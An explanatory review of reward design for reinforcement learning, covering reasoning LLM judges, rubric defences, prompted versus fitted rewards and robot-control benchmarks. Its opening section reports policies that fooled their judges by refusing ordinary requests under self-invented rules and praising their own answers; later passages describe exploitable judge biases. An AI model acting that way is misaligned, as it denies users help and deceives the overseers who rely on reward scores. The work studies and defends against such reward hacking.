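A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a score is usually more accurate. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a judge also trains better policies. The gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9. The researchers then fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some learned to give the score immediately, which makes them much like ordinary reward models. Others were first trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for scores closer to the gold judge's.

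Three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters trained for up to 1,200 steps on rewards from these judges. The table compares several judges. Its agreement scores cover responses outside each judge's training data, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies' gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
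| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell |
| The same, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 85.9 | rose |
| 8 billion, reasoning imitated from the gold judge | 89.3 | rose |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge poorly predicted the gold scores of policies trained with it. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less often than the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, but its policies ended with far higher gold scores. Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges showed the usual overoptimisation, and most reached the top score from their own judge while their gold score rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall. A KL penalty didn't prevent the fall.

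With the reasoning judges, the gold score improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. The researchers read the outputs and found that the policies had learned to deceive the gold judge. In the roughly 100 outputs they read from the policy they examined most closely, it consistently refused ordinary requests, justified the refusal with a rule it had made up, and added its own favourable assessment of the answer. The gold judge still gave high scores after the researchers added instructions aimed at this behaviour.

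The trick also worked on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The benchmark uses different prompts and compares pairs of responses instead of scoring them one at a time, so the policy had not just adapted to one prompt format. However, GPT-4.1 and the gold judge both come from OpenAI, so they may share some weaknesses.

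The high gold scores alone don't show that reasoning judges solve overoptimisation. Reasoning alone can't explain those scores, because judges that learned to reason without the gold judge's examples still led to ordinary overoptimisation. Imitating those examples probably made the small judges vulnerable to the same tricks as the gold judge, so a policy that learned to deceive a small judge could also deceive the gold judge.

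Longer reasoning did help against the usual kind of overoptimisation. Judges that wrote about 43 tokens before scoring were easier to exploit than those that wrote 200, and policies got their highest gold scores with judges that wrote nearly 1,000. But this takes a lot of compute, and Liu and colleagues used as many machines to run the reasoning judges as to train the policies. Anyone who uses such a judge should also have people read samples of the output, especially after a sudden jump in the score.

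### Making rubrics harder to exploit

A policy can learn to satisfy the criterion "well organised" on every prompt by opening each answer with a tidy summary, whatever the answer contains. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) makes such shortcuts less reliable by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step. It uses the same reduced rubric for all responses to a prompt, so their rewards remain comparable, and it needs no extra calls to the judge.

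The researchers' explanation concerns how noisy the reward becomes. Call a response's lead on a criterion the criterion's weight times the difference between its verdict and the group's average verdict. If training drops each criterion with probability f, the response's total lead shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − f, which GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels. Its variance is

f × (1 − f) × (sum of the squared leads)

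Suppose two responses are each 4 points ahead of their group. One gets its whole lead from a single criterion, and the other leads by 1 point on each of four. With f = 0.5, both keep an average lead of 2 points, but the variance of that lead is 0.25 × 16 = 4 for the first and 0.25 × 4 = 1 for the second. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from a response that is better in several ways than from one that relies on a single trick. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as an intuition and haven't established that it causes the benefit.

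They trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as the gold judge. The table shows gold scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy on benchmarks outside the training data.

| Benchmark | Criteria dropped | Best gold score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | none | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
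| Science | none | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak. On the science benchmark, the gold score still fell 16.4 points from its best value by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have produced a policy scoring 67.5, well above the dropout run's final score of about 53. Dropout is therefore most useful to developers who can't check a gold score often enough to find the peak.

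Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria. If training drops each criterion independently half the time, it drops both criteria in a pair only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together improved the gold score further in both domains and at all three model sizes. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, as did a different method that gives more weight to the criteria on which responses differ most. Each result comes from one run. Dropout also cannot add criteria that the rubric lacks.

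*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing criteria before training begins. One language model writes a response that satisfies the whole rubric but fails the task in some way. If a second model confirms that the defect is serious, a third revises the rubric to catch it. The method keeps the revision only if the flawed response now loses credit and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria remain. The cycle repeats up to seven times for each prompt.

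The revised rubrics picked the better of two responses in 77.1% of cases, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in a single step and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible defects instead of writing a flawed response, probably because some of the revisions addressed problems that didn't exist. The rubrics hardly grew, from 4.36 criteria to 4.66 on one benchmark, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them.

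In reinforcement learning on 2,000 prompts, the revised rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating them, but the size of the advantage varied. On a benchmark that corrects for length, a 3-billion-parameter policy won 24.3% of comparisons with the revised rubrics and 18.2% with single-step rubrics, while a stronger 4-billion-parameter policy won 42.4% and 41.7%. The judge was GPT-4.1, which Liu and colleagues' policies had fooled, and the experiment didn't track a gold score during training to see whether it eventually fell. The method also needs many model calls for each rubric, and any mistake the confirming model makes about a defect becomes part of the reward.

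### Reward code fitted to one learner

Reward code involves no judge during training, but repeated revision can overfit it to the conditions of the trial. An engineer tries a reward, watches what the policy does, adjusts the code and tries again, eventually keeping a reward that worked with a particular learning algorithm and its settings. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) confirmed in computer experiments that rewards can be overfitted in this way, and they found the same problem when they observed experts designing rewards.

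The feeding robot shows how this can happen. Under the reward described earlier, a successful meal earns 0.8 per step for 50 steps, while hovering near the mouth earns 0.3 per step for 200. Which behavior earns more in total depends on the discount factor, the constant that multiplies rewards once for each step of delay, so that later rewards count less.

| Discount factor | Return for feeding | Return for hovering |
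|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 31.6 | 26.0 |
| 0.999 | 39.0 | 54.4 |
| 1 (no discount) | 40.0 | 60.0 |

An engineer who tested this code only with a discount factor of 0.99 would see the robot feed people and approve the reward, but a colleague who reused it with 0.999 would get a robot that hovers. Booth and colleagues found that experts typically judge each state and action by itself, although the algorithm maximises the total reward. That habit would produce this reward, since each step of a successful meal deserves more than a step of hovering.

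Their experts were people, but language models that write reward code often go through the same cycle. A first draft written before any training can't be overfitted to a training run, but the risk grows when a system trains policies on many candidate rewards and keeps the best one, as Eureka does. Before reusing such a reward, a developer should train on it again with a different algorithm, discount factor and random seed. Comparing the returns of a few known good and bad attempts, as in the table, also helps and requires no training.

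### Tasks that language models judge poorly

Better rubrics and longer reasoning help only if the judge can recognise good work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this on proposals for AI safety research, whose quality can't be checked with a program. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

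Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and nearly all the others scored within the range expected from guessing. Because there were so few pairs, each model's figure has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Even Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general agent benchmarks, scored near chance.

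Some of the errors came from biases that a policy could exploit. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also overrated proposals that directly answered the question in the prompt, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. Removing the question from the prompt raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Training a policy against such a judge would probably teach it to restate the question more closely instead of proposing better research.

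The human labels are not very reliable either. Before discussion, and without selecting for confidence, researchers who rated the same proposals agreed on only 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. They spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time and resources to form a considered opinion. More reasoning raised Fable 5's accuracy from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest, but it didn't consistently help the other models tested.

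Language models do much better at research decisions when they can see the results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models chose a series of experiments on eight AI research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computation of the best human expert to reach the same score, although the estimate of its advantage ranges from 1.15 to 4.37 times. A model that sees an experiment's outcome can correct a poor first guess, whereas a judge in *TASTE* has only the text of the proposal. For proposals that are easy to test, a developer would therefore do better to base the reward on the results than on a model's opinion of the proposal.

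## The first direct comparison, in bargaining and negotiation tasks

Kwon and colleagues made the first direct comparison between agents trained on a fitted reward and agents trained on a prompted one in 2023, when asking a language model for the reward was a new idea. They used GPT-3 to judge agents in simple games and negotiations. In two of the three tasks, they also fitted a small neural network to the examples given to GPT-3. Agents trained on GPT-3's judgments did much better, but the two rewards differed in so many ways that it is hard to tell why.

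### A yes or no from GPT-3

The user supplies their part of the prompt once, before training. After each attempt by the agent, a program puts together the full prompt from four pieces of text:

1. a description of the task, such as two people dividing books, hats and balls
2. the user's examples of the behaviour they want, or a description of it
3. a record of what the agent just did
4. a question, such as "Is Alice a versatile negotiator?"

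The program searches GPT-3's text answer and gives the agent a reward of 1 if it finds "yes" or 0 if it finds "no". If it finds neither, it leaves that attempt out of training.

The fitted network also returned 1 or 0. It received the same examples as numbers instead of text. The researchers considered this an easier problem, but it meant the network couldn't use any explanation that came with the examples.

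Kwon and colleagues wrote a true rule for each invented user and used it to measure two kinds of accuracy. *Labelling accuracy* is the share of attempts that the reward labels as the true rule would. *Agent accuracy* is how often the trained agent behaves as the true rule requires. The table gives averages over all users or styles and over three training runs.

| Task | GPT-3's rival | Labelling: GPT-3 | Labelling: rival | Agent: GPT-3 | Agent: rival | Agent: true reward |
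|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game | fitted network | 91% | 67% | 90% | 67% | 100% |
| Matrix games | GPT-3 without the user's goal | 61% | 19% | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Negotiation | fitted network | 90% | 50% | 80% | 33% | 84% |

### One example and an explanation

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. The agent plays second on behalf of one of five invented users. One user rejects any share below 30%, and another rejects any share below 60%. A third rejects unfair offers below $10, a fourth rejects unfair offers below $100, and the fifth rejects anything except an equal split.

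With ten labelled examples and no explanations, GPT-3 and the network did about equally well, because ten random splits are enough to roughly locate a single threshold. With only one example each, the network got much worse, while GPT-3, which also received a short explanation of the example, stayed accurate. Without the explanation, GPT-3's labelling accuracy fell by 32 points on average, and its agents' accuracy fell by 29. GPT-3's average lead over the network in labelling this game was only 24 points, so the explanation may account for most or all of that lead.

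The prompt for the user who wants at least 30% shows why the explanation mattered so much. In its one example, the agent rejects an offer of $0.22 out of $10. Kwon and colleagues' explanation begins "P2 receives $0.22 < $3 so P2 should reject this offer" (P2 is the second player). They point out that the prompt never explicitly mentions the user's objective, but the explanation includes the $3 threshold. The network received only the split, the rejection and the label "yes".

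No method could work out the threshold from that label alone. A user who wants at least 30% and a user who wants at least 60% would both reject $0.22, but they disagree about every offer between 30% and 60%. If offers are spread evenly, that is 30% of them. Any rule fitted to this example is wrong about each of those offers for one user or the other, so its accuracy averaged over the two users can't exceed 85%. The experiment shows that GPT-3 can apply a rule stated in a sentence, which is convenient for the user, but not that it learns more than a network from the same label.

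The researchers kept the version of the network that scored best on the 50 proposals they used for testing, so its reported accuracy is probably a little too high.

The game also couldn't test the effects of distribution shift. The agent can only accept or reject offers, and its choices don't affect which offers it gets, so training never leads it to new kinds of offers. GPT-3 labelled the 50 proposals in advance, and its saved answers served as the reward. As one would expect, agent accuracy closely followed labelling accuracy.

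### Negotiating in a chosen style

The negotiation task lasts longer and gives the agent more freedom. Alice, the agent, and Bob, a partner with a fixed policy, exchange proposals for dividing books, hats and balls. Each privately values each item and can earn at most 10 points. If they fail to agree, both get zero. Alice first learned to imitate human negotiators, then trained by reinforcement learning to negotiate in one of four styles. The styles are versatile (never makes the same proposal twice), stubborn (keeps repeating the same proposal), competitive (finishes with more points than Bob) and push-over (finishes with fewer points than Bob).

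GPT-3 received three examples of a style, each with a yes-or-no label and a short explanation. On average, agents trained on its judgments were 46 percentage points more accurate than agents trained on the fitted network, and 4 points less accurate than agents trained on the true reward. Results varied widely between styles and runs. The true reward was also an imperfect upper bound on accuracy, because agents trained on it to be competitive more often failed to reach a deal, which counts as failing to beat Bob.

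The agents' behaviour reflected their styles. On average, competitive agents finished 2.9 points ahead of Bob, and push-overs finished 3.0 points behind. In a typical negotiation, 99% of a versatile agent's messages were different from one another, compared with 52% for a stubborn agent.

Kwon and colleagues then gave the network more labels to see when its labelling would match GPT-3's. It needed hundreds more, and their charts extend to between 300 and 500, depending on the style. That is a hundred times as many examples, but they may not take long to label. Christiano and colleagues' backflip labels took less than an hour, though a negotiation takes longer to read than a short clip does to watch. Kwon and colleagues measured only the labelling accuracy of these networks, so their results don't show how many labels would have produced equally good agents.

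They also varied the prompt for the stubborn style, where GPT-3's labelling accuracy was 97% and the network's was 58%. GPT-3's accuracy averaged 91% when "stubborn" was replaced with synonyms, including the obscure "froward", and 93% with different example negotiations. Changing the explanations lowered it most, to an average of 79% across good, poor and missing ones. GPT-3 was still more accurate than the network in every case, even with no explanation. But the question at the end of the prompt still named the style, which gave GPT-3 information that the network never received.

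### Equal labelling accuracy, unequal agents

GPT-3 labelled three of the four styles more accurately than the network did. On the versatile style, the two were about equally accurate, yet GPT-3's labels trained a much better agent. The network answered "no" 96% of the time. This was usually correct, because about 70% of the agent's negotiations weren't versatile, but an agent learns very little from a reward that is nearly always zero.

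Suppose 30 of 100 negotiations are versatile. The table compares two invented rewards that each label 70 of the 100 correctly.

| Reward | Versatile negotiations that earn 1 | Others that earn 1 | Labelling accuracy | Average advantage of being versatile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 70% | 0 |
| "Yes" 48 times | 24 of 30 | 24 of 70 | 70% | 0.80 − 0.34 = 0.46 |

Training on the second reward makes the agent more versatile despite the 30 mistakes. Training on the first changes nothing.

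*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* contains a general result about this problem. It concerns *reward variance*, which measures how widely a reward spreads its scores over the policy's own responses. For a yes/no reward that answers "yes" with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), or 0.25 for the second reward in the table and 0.04 for a network that says "yes" 4% of the time. The paper proves that the training time needed for a given improvement has a lower limit proportional to

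(reward variance)^(−1/3)

when everything else stays the same. Going from 0.25 to 0.04 therefore nearly doubles the minimum time, and the actual delay can be much longer.

The same paper tests an extreme case on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model. The researchers moved the gold reward's scores closer together without changing their order, which left the reward perfectly accurate but with a variance of only 0.11. Over the same number of training steps, this reward improved the policy less than some fitted rewards that ordered no more than 66% of the policy's own responses correctly but had variances of up to 0.63. All the rewards were on the same overall scale. Accuracy still matters in longer runs, because the gold score levels off sooner under an inaccurate reward and may then fall.

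A test with GPT-2, a much smaller language model than GPT-3, shows the same gap between labelling accuracy and the accuracy of the trained agents. On the negotiation task, GPT-2 labelled 24 points more accurately than the fitted network, but the agents trained with GPT-2 were 2.7 points less accurate than the network's. Kwon and colleagues don't explain this result. GPT-2 was 15 points behind GPT-3 in labelling, but its agents were 49 points behind. The prompted reward's success therefore depended on the choice of language model.

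### Matrix games and ten users

Agents trained with Kwon and colleagues' method outperformed agents trained on supervised rewards in two of the three tasks. Their abstract claims this for all three, but the matrix games had no supervised baseline. In these games, two players each choose between two actions. GPT-3 was given a list of the outcomes, without examples, and had to pick those that met a named goal: the highest total reward, equal rewards, the best result for the worse-off player, or Pareto-optimality, where nobody can gain without someone else losing. The baseline was GPT-3 with the same list but no goal, which did about as well as guessing.

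In the games, GPT-3 could apply familiar concepts without labels. Agents trained with its rewards always chose a correct outcome for total reward and equality, and did so in 75% of cases for the other two goals. The agents had an easier task than GPT-3, because an agent needed to find only one correct outcome, while GPT-3's answer counted as wrong if it included any incorrect outcome. GPT-3 did worse on most goals when the researchers shuffled the rewards between outcomes, perhaps because it had seen the standard versions of the games in pretraining. The researchers had also tuned the wording of the prompt on one of the four games.

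The headline figure of a 35% average advantage matches the average of the three gaps in agent accuracy (23, 34 and 47 points). Without the matrix games, the average is still 35 points, so the missing baseline affects the claim about three tasks but not the size of the advantage.

The study with ten people also had no fitted reward. Each person chose a negotiating style, picked three example negotiations, and labelled and explained them. The researchers trained one agent on these answers and another on the same answers with every yes and no reversed. The users rated the first agent 3.72 out of 5 for alignment with their style and the second 1.56. This was a weak test because the second agent was trained to do the opposite of what users wanted, and an agent trained without any style would have been harder to beat. But the users chose their own styles and judged the results without knowing the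 researchers' definitions, so the method can evidently make an agent follow a real person's wishes.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Both rewards should use everything the user supplied. The network in the ultimatum game couldn't take the explanation "$0.22 < $3" as input, but a program could have used that rule to label 1,000 invented splits correctly without more work from the user. Experimenters could instead fit a reward model that accepts text, so that its input can include the explanation. They could also replace a word like "stubborn" with a made-up one to separate the effect of the examples from that of the language model's prior knowledge.

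Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, used a control of this kind for text classification. They replaced the answer words in a prompt, such as "yes" and "no", with random first names. This removed most of the prompt's benefit on a dataset of 250 examples. It made almost no difference on a dataset of nearly 400,000, because the model had enough data to learn what the names stood for.

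The two rewards should also use the same pretrained model. Kwon and colleagues compared a 175-billion-parameter language model with a network that had no pretraining, so their result combines the effects of prompting and pretraining. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) found the same flaw in research on text classification. Several studies had reported that prompted models handle unfamiliar data better than fine-tuned ones, but most had prompted very large models and fine-tuned much smaller ones.

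Mosbach and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven models of 125 million to 30 billion parameters, using the same 16 examples for both methods. Fine-tuning generally did as well as prompting or better on test sentences designed so that superficial cues would fail. On one task, fine-tuning was 11 points more accurate than prompting at 13 billion parameters and about equal at 30 billion. The tasks were sentence classification, with no policy to train, and both methods gave erratic results. Still, the results make it likely that much of GPT-3's lead came from pretraining. A fitted reward can also use pretraining, as in Jelley and colleagues' console game.

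Results at a single number of labels can favour either side, so a fair comparison needs a curve for each method. Three examples are close to the worst case for a fitted network. Le Scao and Rush summarise two such curves in one number:

advantage = average, over every accuracy that both methods reach, of (labels the first method needs − labels the second method needs)

Suppose a fitted reward needs 100 labels to reach 70% accuracy and 300 to reach 90%, while a prompted one needs 10 and 30. The prompt saves 90 labels at 70% accuracy and 270 at 90%, or 180 on average across that range if accuracy rises linearly with labels for both rewards. In experiments that fine-tuned the same model with and without a prompt, the prompt saved about 280 labels on one task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and about 3,500 on a second task of the same kind. On a task about word meanings,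 the prompted version needed 424 more labels than the unprompted one. When comparing rewards, this calculation should use the accuracy of the trained agents, since the versatile style and GPT-2 both show that labelling accuracy can mislead.

A comparison should optimise each reward by the same amount, put the scores on the same scale, and report results from several points in training. A reward with high variance may give better results than another reward early in training and worse results later, so which one does best can depend on when the experimenter stops. It can also depend on the starting policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* compared four public reward models and found that different ones worked best for different language models, so a comparison should include more than one starting policy.

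The evaluator has to be independent of both rewards. Kwon and colleagues' formulas are more independent than a second language model would be, because neither GPT-3 nor the fitted network was used to create them. But the researchers who wrote the formulas also wrote the explanations in GPT-3's prompt. For the stubborn style, the formula checks whether Alice "repeatedly suggests the same proposal", and one explanation is that she "repeatedly suggested the same proposal". Explanations from people who hadn't seen the formula would make the test fairer. The user study had such explanations, but no formula to check the agents against.

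Finally, the experimenter should freeze each reward and train a new policy on it, for the reasons McKinney and colleagues' running robots illustrate. Kwon and colleagues did this, completing both the prompt and the network before they trained the agents. However, the negotiation agents made only one pass through 250 negotiations, so neither reward underwent the long optimisation that exposes most of the failures described in earlier sections. The study therefore can't show which reward would have been more reliable under that optimisation.

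### Later negotiation agents

Later researchers have reused the design in new settings. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) keeps the reward of 1 or 0 from a prompted language model, but first has the user explain in a dialogue what they value. The model then reads the whole trajectory, so it can reward patterns over many steps, such as never repeating a proposal.

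*Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (2024) uses a language model to work out the rewards from negotiations about fruit and meeting times, and confirms that the choice of model matters. On one of two measures, replacing a smaller version of Google's PaLM 2 with a larger one reduced the average error from 0.46 to 0.02 for fruit and from 0.42 to 0.12 for meetings. For meetings that ended in a valid agreement, though, the larger model had a higher error (0.16 against 0.05).

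Two projects train negotiators without a judge. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), a program rewards the seller according to the value of the deal, with a fixed penalty for failing to agree and small penalties for badly formed messages and for prolonging the talks. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also rewards the economic result, and its 30-billion-parameter agent earned more than twice the reward of much larger models, including GPT-5.4. A program could also have scored all four of Kwon and colleagues' styles, and they used one to measure accuracy. But some of their ten users asked for styles such as "polite" and "considerate", which have no obvious formula, so a developer who wants them has to choose between a judge and a fitted reward.

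## Comparisons in robot control and video games

Robot simulators and video games come with a hand-written reward or a test of success, so researchers can score every method by the same rule. Many of the best-known results for LLM-specified rewards come from these environments, but often without a learned reward for comparison. Some studies compare the language model's reward with rewards that people wrote, and others with a second reward from the same model. The studies that include a learned reward fit it to a language model's labels or to demonstrations. None of the studies below compares a prompted reward with one fitted to comparisons made by people.

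### Against rewards written by people

*Eureka* (2023) reports the best-known of these results, using GPT-4 to write many candidate rewards and revise the best of them. The resulting rewards did at least as well as human-written ones on every task in Isaac, a suite of simulated robots, and on 15 of 20 tasks in Dexterity, a suite for robot hands. Rewards written by the weaker GPT-3.5 did worse but still matched or beat the human-written ones on most Isaac tasks. GPT-4 normally receives a summary of how training went before each revision. Without these summaries, the average score on Isaac fell by 28.6%.

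Most of the generated rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones but still trained better policies, so a reward's similarity to an expert's formula is a poor indicator of its quality.

The experiment didn't include a learned reward, so it doesn't show whether one would have done as well, and the previous section's conditions for a fair comparison can't be applied. A learned reward would have been easy to add, because Eureka already uses the true measure of success to choose among its candidates. The same measure could have labelled thousands of comparisons without error, as Tien and colleagues' formula did for the feeding robot.

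### Instructions about how to do a task

Users often care how an agent does a task as well as whether it finishes. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to turn such wishes into reward code for three simulated worlds. In the first, a rescue agent had to deliver all the supplies of one type before starting on another. In the second, a household robot had to alternate between apples and eggs, and avoid a stool when handling an egg. The third was a cooking game with a preferred order for chopping vegetables.

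In the first two worlds, the current state and action don't show what the agent delivered last, so an ordinary reward function can't reward the right order. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o write one function that scores the choice of the next subtask, given the previous one, and another that scores each movement, given the current subtask.

Among policies that completed the task, 77% of those trained on the two-part reward followed the ordering instruction perfectly in the rescue world, 88% in the household and 93% in the kitchen. With an ordinary reward from GPT-4o, the figures were 12.5%, 0% and 10%. The household robot trained on the ordinary reward also went near the stool more than a robot that had no instructions about it. The code applied the penalty only when the robot picked up or put down an egg, not while it was on its way to do so.

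Thirty people watched videos of the agents and rated from 1 to 5 how well the behaviour matched the instructions, without knowing which method had produced which agent. In the rescue world, agents trained with the two-part reward scored 4.64 overall, and those trained with the ordinary reward scored 3.46. In the kitchen, the scores were 4.47 and 1.70. This is good evidence that agents can follow stated preferences when the reward has the necessary information.

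The study compares two kinds of reward code fairly in most respects, using the same language model and training method for both and independent raters, but it does not test a learned reward. A learned reward that scores single steps would also lack information about which item was delivered last. A developer could fix this for either learned or coded rewards by adding that item to the state.

### Rewards fitted to a language model's preferences

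Motif, a method from 2024, trains an agent to play NetHack, a long and unpredictable dungeon game. A language model compares pairs of observations, and a reward model learns from its answers. To encourage exploration, Motif divides the reward by the cube of the number of times the agent has seen the same observation in the current playthrough, so a reward of 1 falls to 1/8 the second time.

Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, compared a reward fitted to a language model's preferences with other ways of getting a reward from a language model. The alternatives were direct scores from the model (as in Kwon and colleagues' study), reward code, and the similarity between the observation and a description of the goal. The tasks involved web pages, the word game Wordle, NetHack and a simulated robot arm.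 Only the preference-based reward worked in all four domains. Direct scores did nearly as well on the short web tasks, but much worse on NetHack.

On the robot arm, reward code worked much better when the language model received extra information. Code that GPT-4o wrote for camera images succeeded 79% of the time when the prompt included an expert demonstration, and 0% when it didn't. Code for position readings succeeded 76% of the time with background knowledge about the simulator and 5% without it. The reward fitted to preferences from PaliGemma, a much smaller model that accepts images, reached 72% without either kind of help. After PaliGemma had some extra training on the robot tasks, policies trained on fitted rewards averaged 89.9 across the four domains, compared with 86.3 for human-designed rewards.

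The advantage over direct scores may arise partly because language models compare better than they score. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to judge attempts at LunarLander, a game in which the agent fires engines to land a craft on a pad. The model's judgments matched the game's reward on 66% of pairs when it compared two attempts, but on only 55% when it scored each from 0 to 10. It gave so many attempts a 0 or a 9 that half of the pairs tied.

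However, training a policy directly on comparisons sometimes works better than first fitting a reward model to them. With error-free labels, a reward model for the lander ordered only about 70% of the comparisons correctly. The policy trained on that model had an average return of 205, while Yu reached 262 by training directly on the comparisons. On three other tasks, the two approaches did about equally well.

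Klissarov and colleagues meet several of the conditions for a fair comparison. For each domain in the main test, the same pretrained model supplied the labels, scores and code, and each result is an average of ten runs. But they didn't vary the number of labels or include human ones, so the study can help readers choose how to use a language model but can't help them decide whether to use one.

They also found that a fitted reward can fail even when labels are easy to obtain. They replaced Motif's counting rule with a prompt that asked for behaviour without repetition. The prompt worked only if the language model kept labelling new behaviour during training and the reward model saw a sequence of observations. When all the labels were collected before training, performance collapsed, probably because the policy changed so often.

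### Fitted rewards against reward code

RL-VLM-F, also from 2024, shows a vision-language model (a language model that accepts images) pairs of pictures of a task and asks which picture in each pair is closer to the goal. It then fits a reward model to the answers. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) compares this learned reward with Eureka's LLM-written reward code on the same ten simulated tasks.

On seven tasks with solid objects, such as opening a drawer or hammering a nail, policies trained on Eureka's reward code succeeded 75.5% of the time on average, compared with 56.8% for RL-VLM-F with 5,000 labels. RL-VLM-F did better than Eureka on all three tasks with cloth, rope and water, using 500 labels for the cloth task and 2,000 for each of the others. This is probably because a few numbers can describe the position of a drawer but not the shape of a crumpled cloth.

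All methods used the same settings for policy training, but the comparison is otherwise uneven. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the code, while Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the pictures. The code could read exact positions, but the fitted reward used only images. Each method had only one label budget, and each result averages three runs. The labels were also poor, since when Gemini chose one of two pictures, it chose the one closer to completion only about 73% of the time.

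CoRe, the method Ni and colleagues propose, adds the two kinds of reward, each limited to between −0.5 and 0.5. It chooses among code candidates by how well they agree with the preference labels, instead of training a policy on each and comparing success rates. Success rates alone can favour the wrong code, such as a reward that has the robot drive in the nail with the hammer's handle. CoRe also has the model compare videos, which raised the accuracy of the model's preferences to about 77%.

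With 500 labels, CoRe succeeded in 99.0% of attempts on the seven solid-object tasks, nearly the same as the benchmark's own detailed reward (99.3%). Its code alone reached 83% and its fitted reward alone 59%. The combination cost $0.37 per run in model calls, compared with $0.79 for RL-VLM-F and $0.03 for Eureka. A developer with a simulator might therefore start with code and add a fitted reward for whatever they can't express in code.

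### Demonstrations and language models together

In *ELEMENTAL* (Chen, Moorman and Gombolay, 2024), GPT-4o receives a picture of a demonstration, the task description and the simulator's variables, and writes code to compute the quantities that seem to matter, such as the distance from hand to handle. The reward is a weighted sum of these quantities, and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning sets the weights. After training, GPT-4o receives the average total of each quantity in the demonstrations and under the trained policy, and revises its list of quantities.

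The study covers nine Isaac tasks with five demonstrations each. It also compares Eureka with plain inverse reinforcement learning, which uses no language model, though this comparison gets little attention in the paper. Eureka did better on seven of the nine tasks. For a four-legged robot called Ant, plain inverse reinforcement learning scored 0.88, Eureka 6.88 and ELEMENTAL 8.49, while the benchmark's own reward led to a score of 7.00. Behaviour cloning failed on all but the simplest tasks.

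ELEMENTAL beat plain inverse reinforcement learning on every task. Both methods use the same demonstrations, so most of the plain method's poor performance seems to come from the inputs to its reward function. This fits Tien and colleagues' finding that one well-chosen input fixed the itch-scratching reward.

ELEMENTAL also beat Eureka on eight tasks, by 42.3% on average. On one task, Eureka never produced code that ran, and the average counts this as a 100% gain. Without that task, the advantage is 35%. The methods were given different information, since Eureka received no demonstrations and the plain method received no task description. The scores are the best of three runs, and ELEMENTAL took about two and a half times as long as Eureka.

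Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, use a demonstration to choose between rewards that GPT-4o has written. They work with recorded data only, so they can't try out a reward in a simulator. They score each candidate by how clearly it favours the expert:

score = ½ × (share of recorded attempts that earn no more than the expert's) + ½ × (share of noisy copies that earn less than the expert's)

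The noisy copies are 10,000 versions of the expert's attempt with small random changes to its states and actions, and the comparison allows a margin of 1%. A candidate that ranks the expert above 90% of the recorded attempts and 70% of the copies scores 0.8. GPT-4o then receives the best and worst candidates and improves the code.

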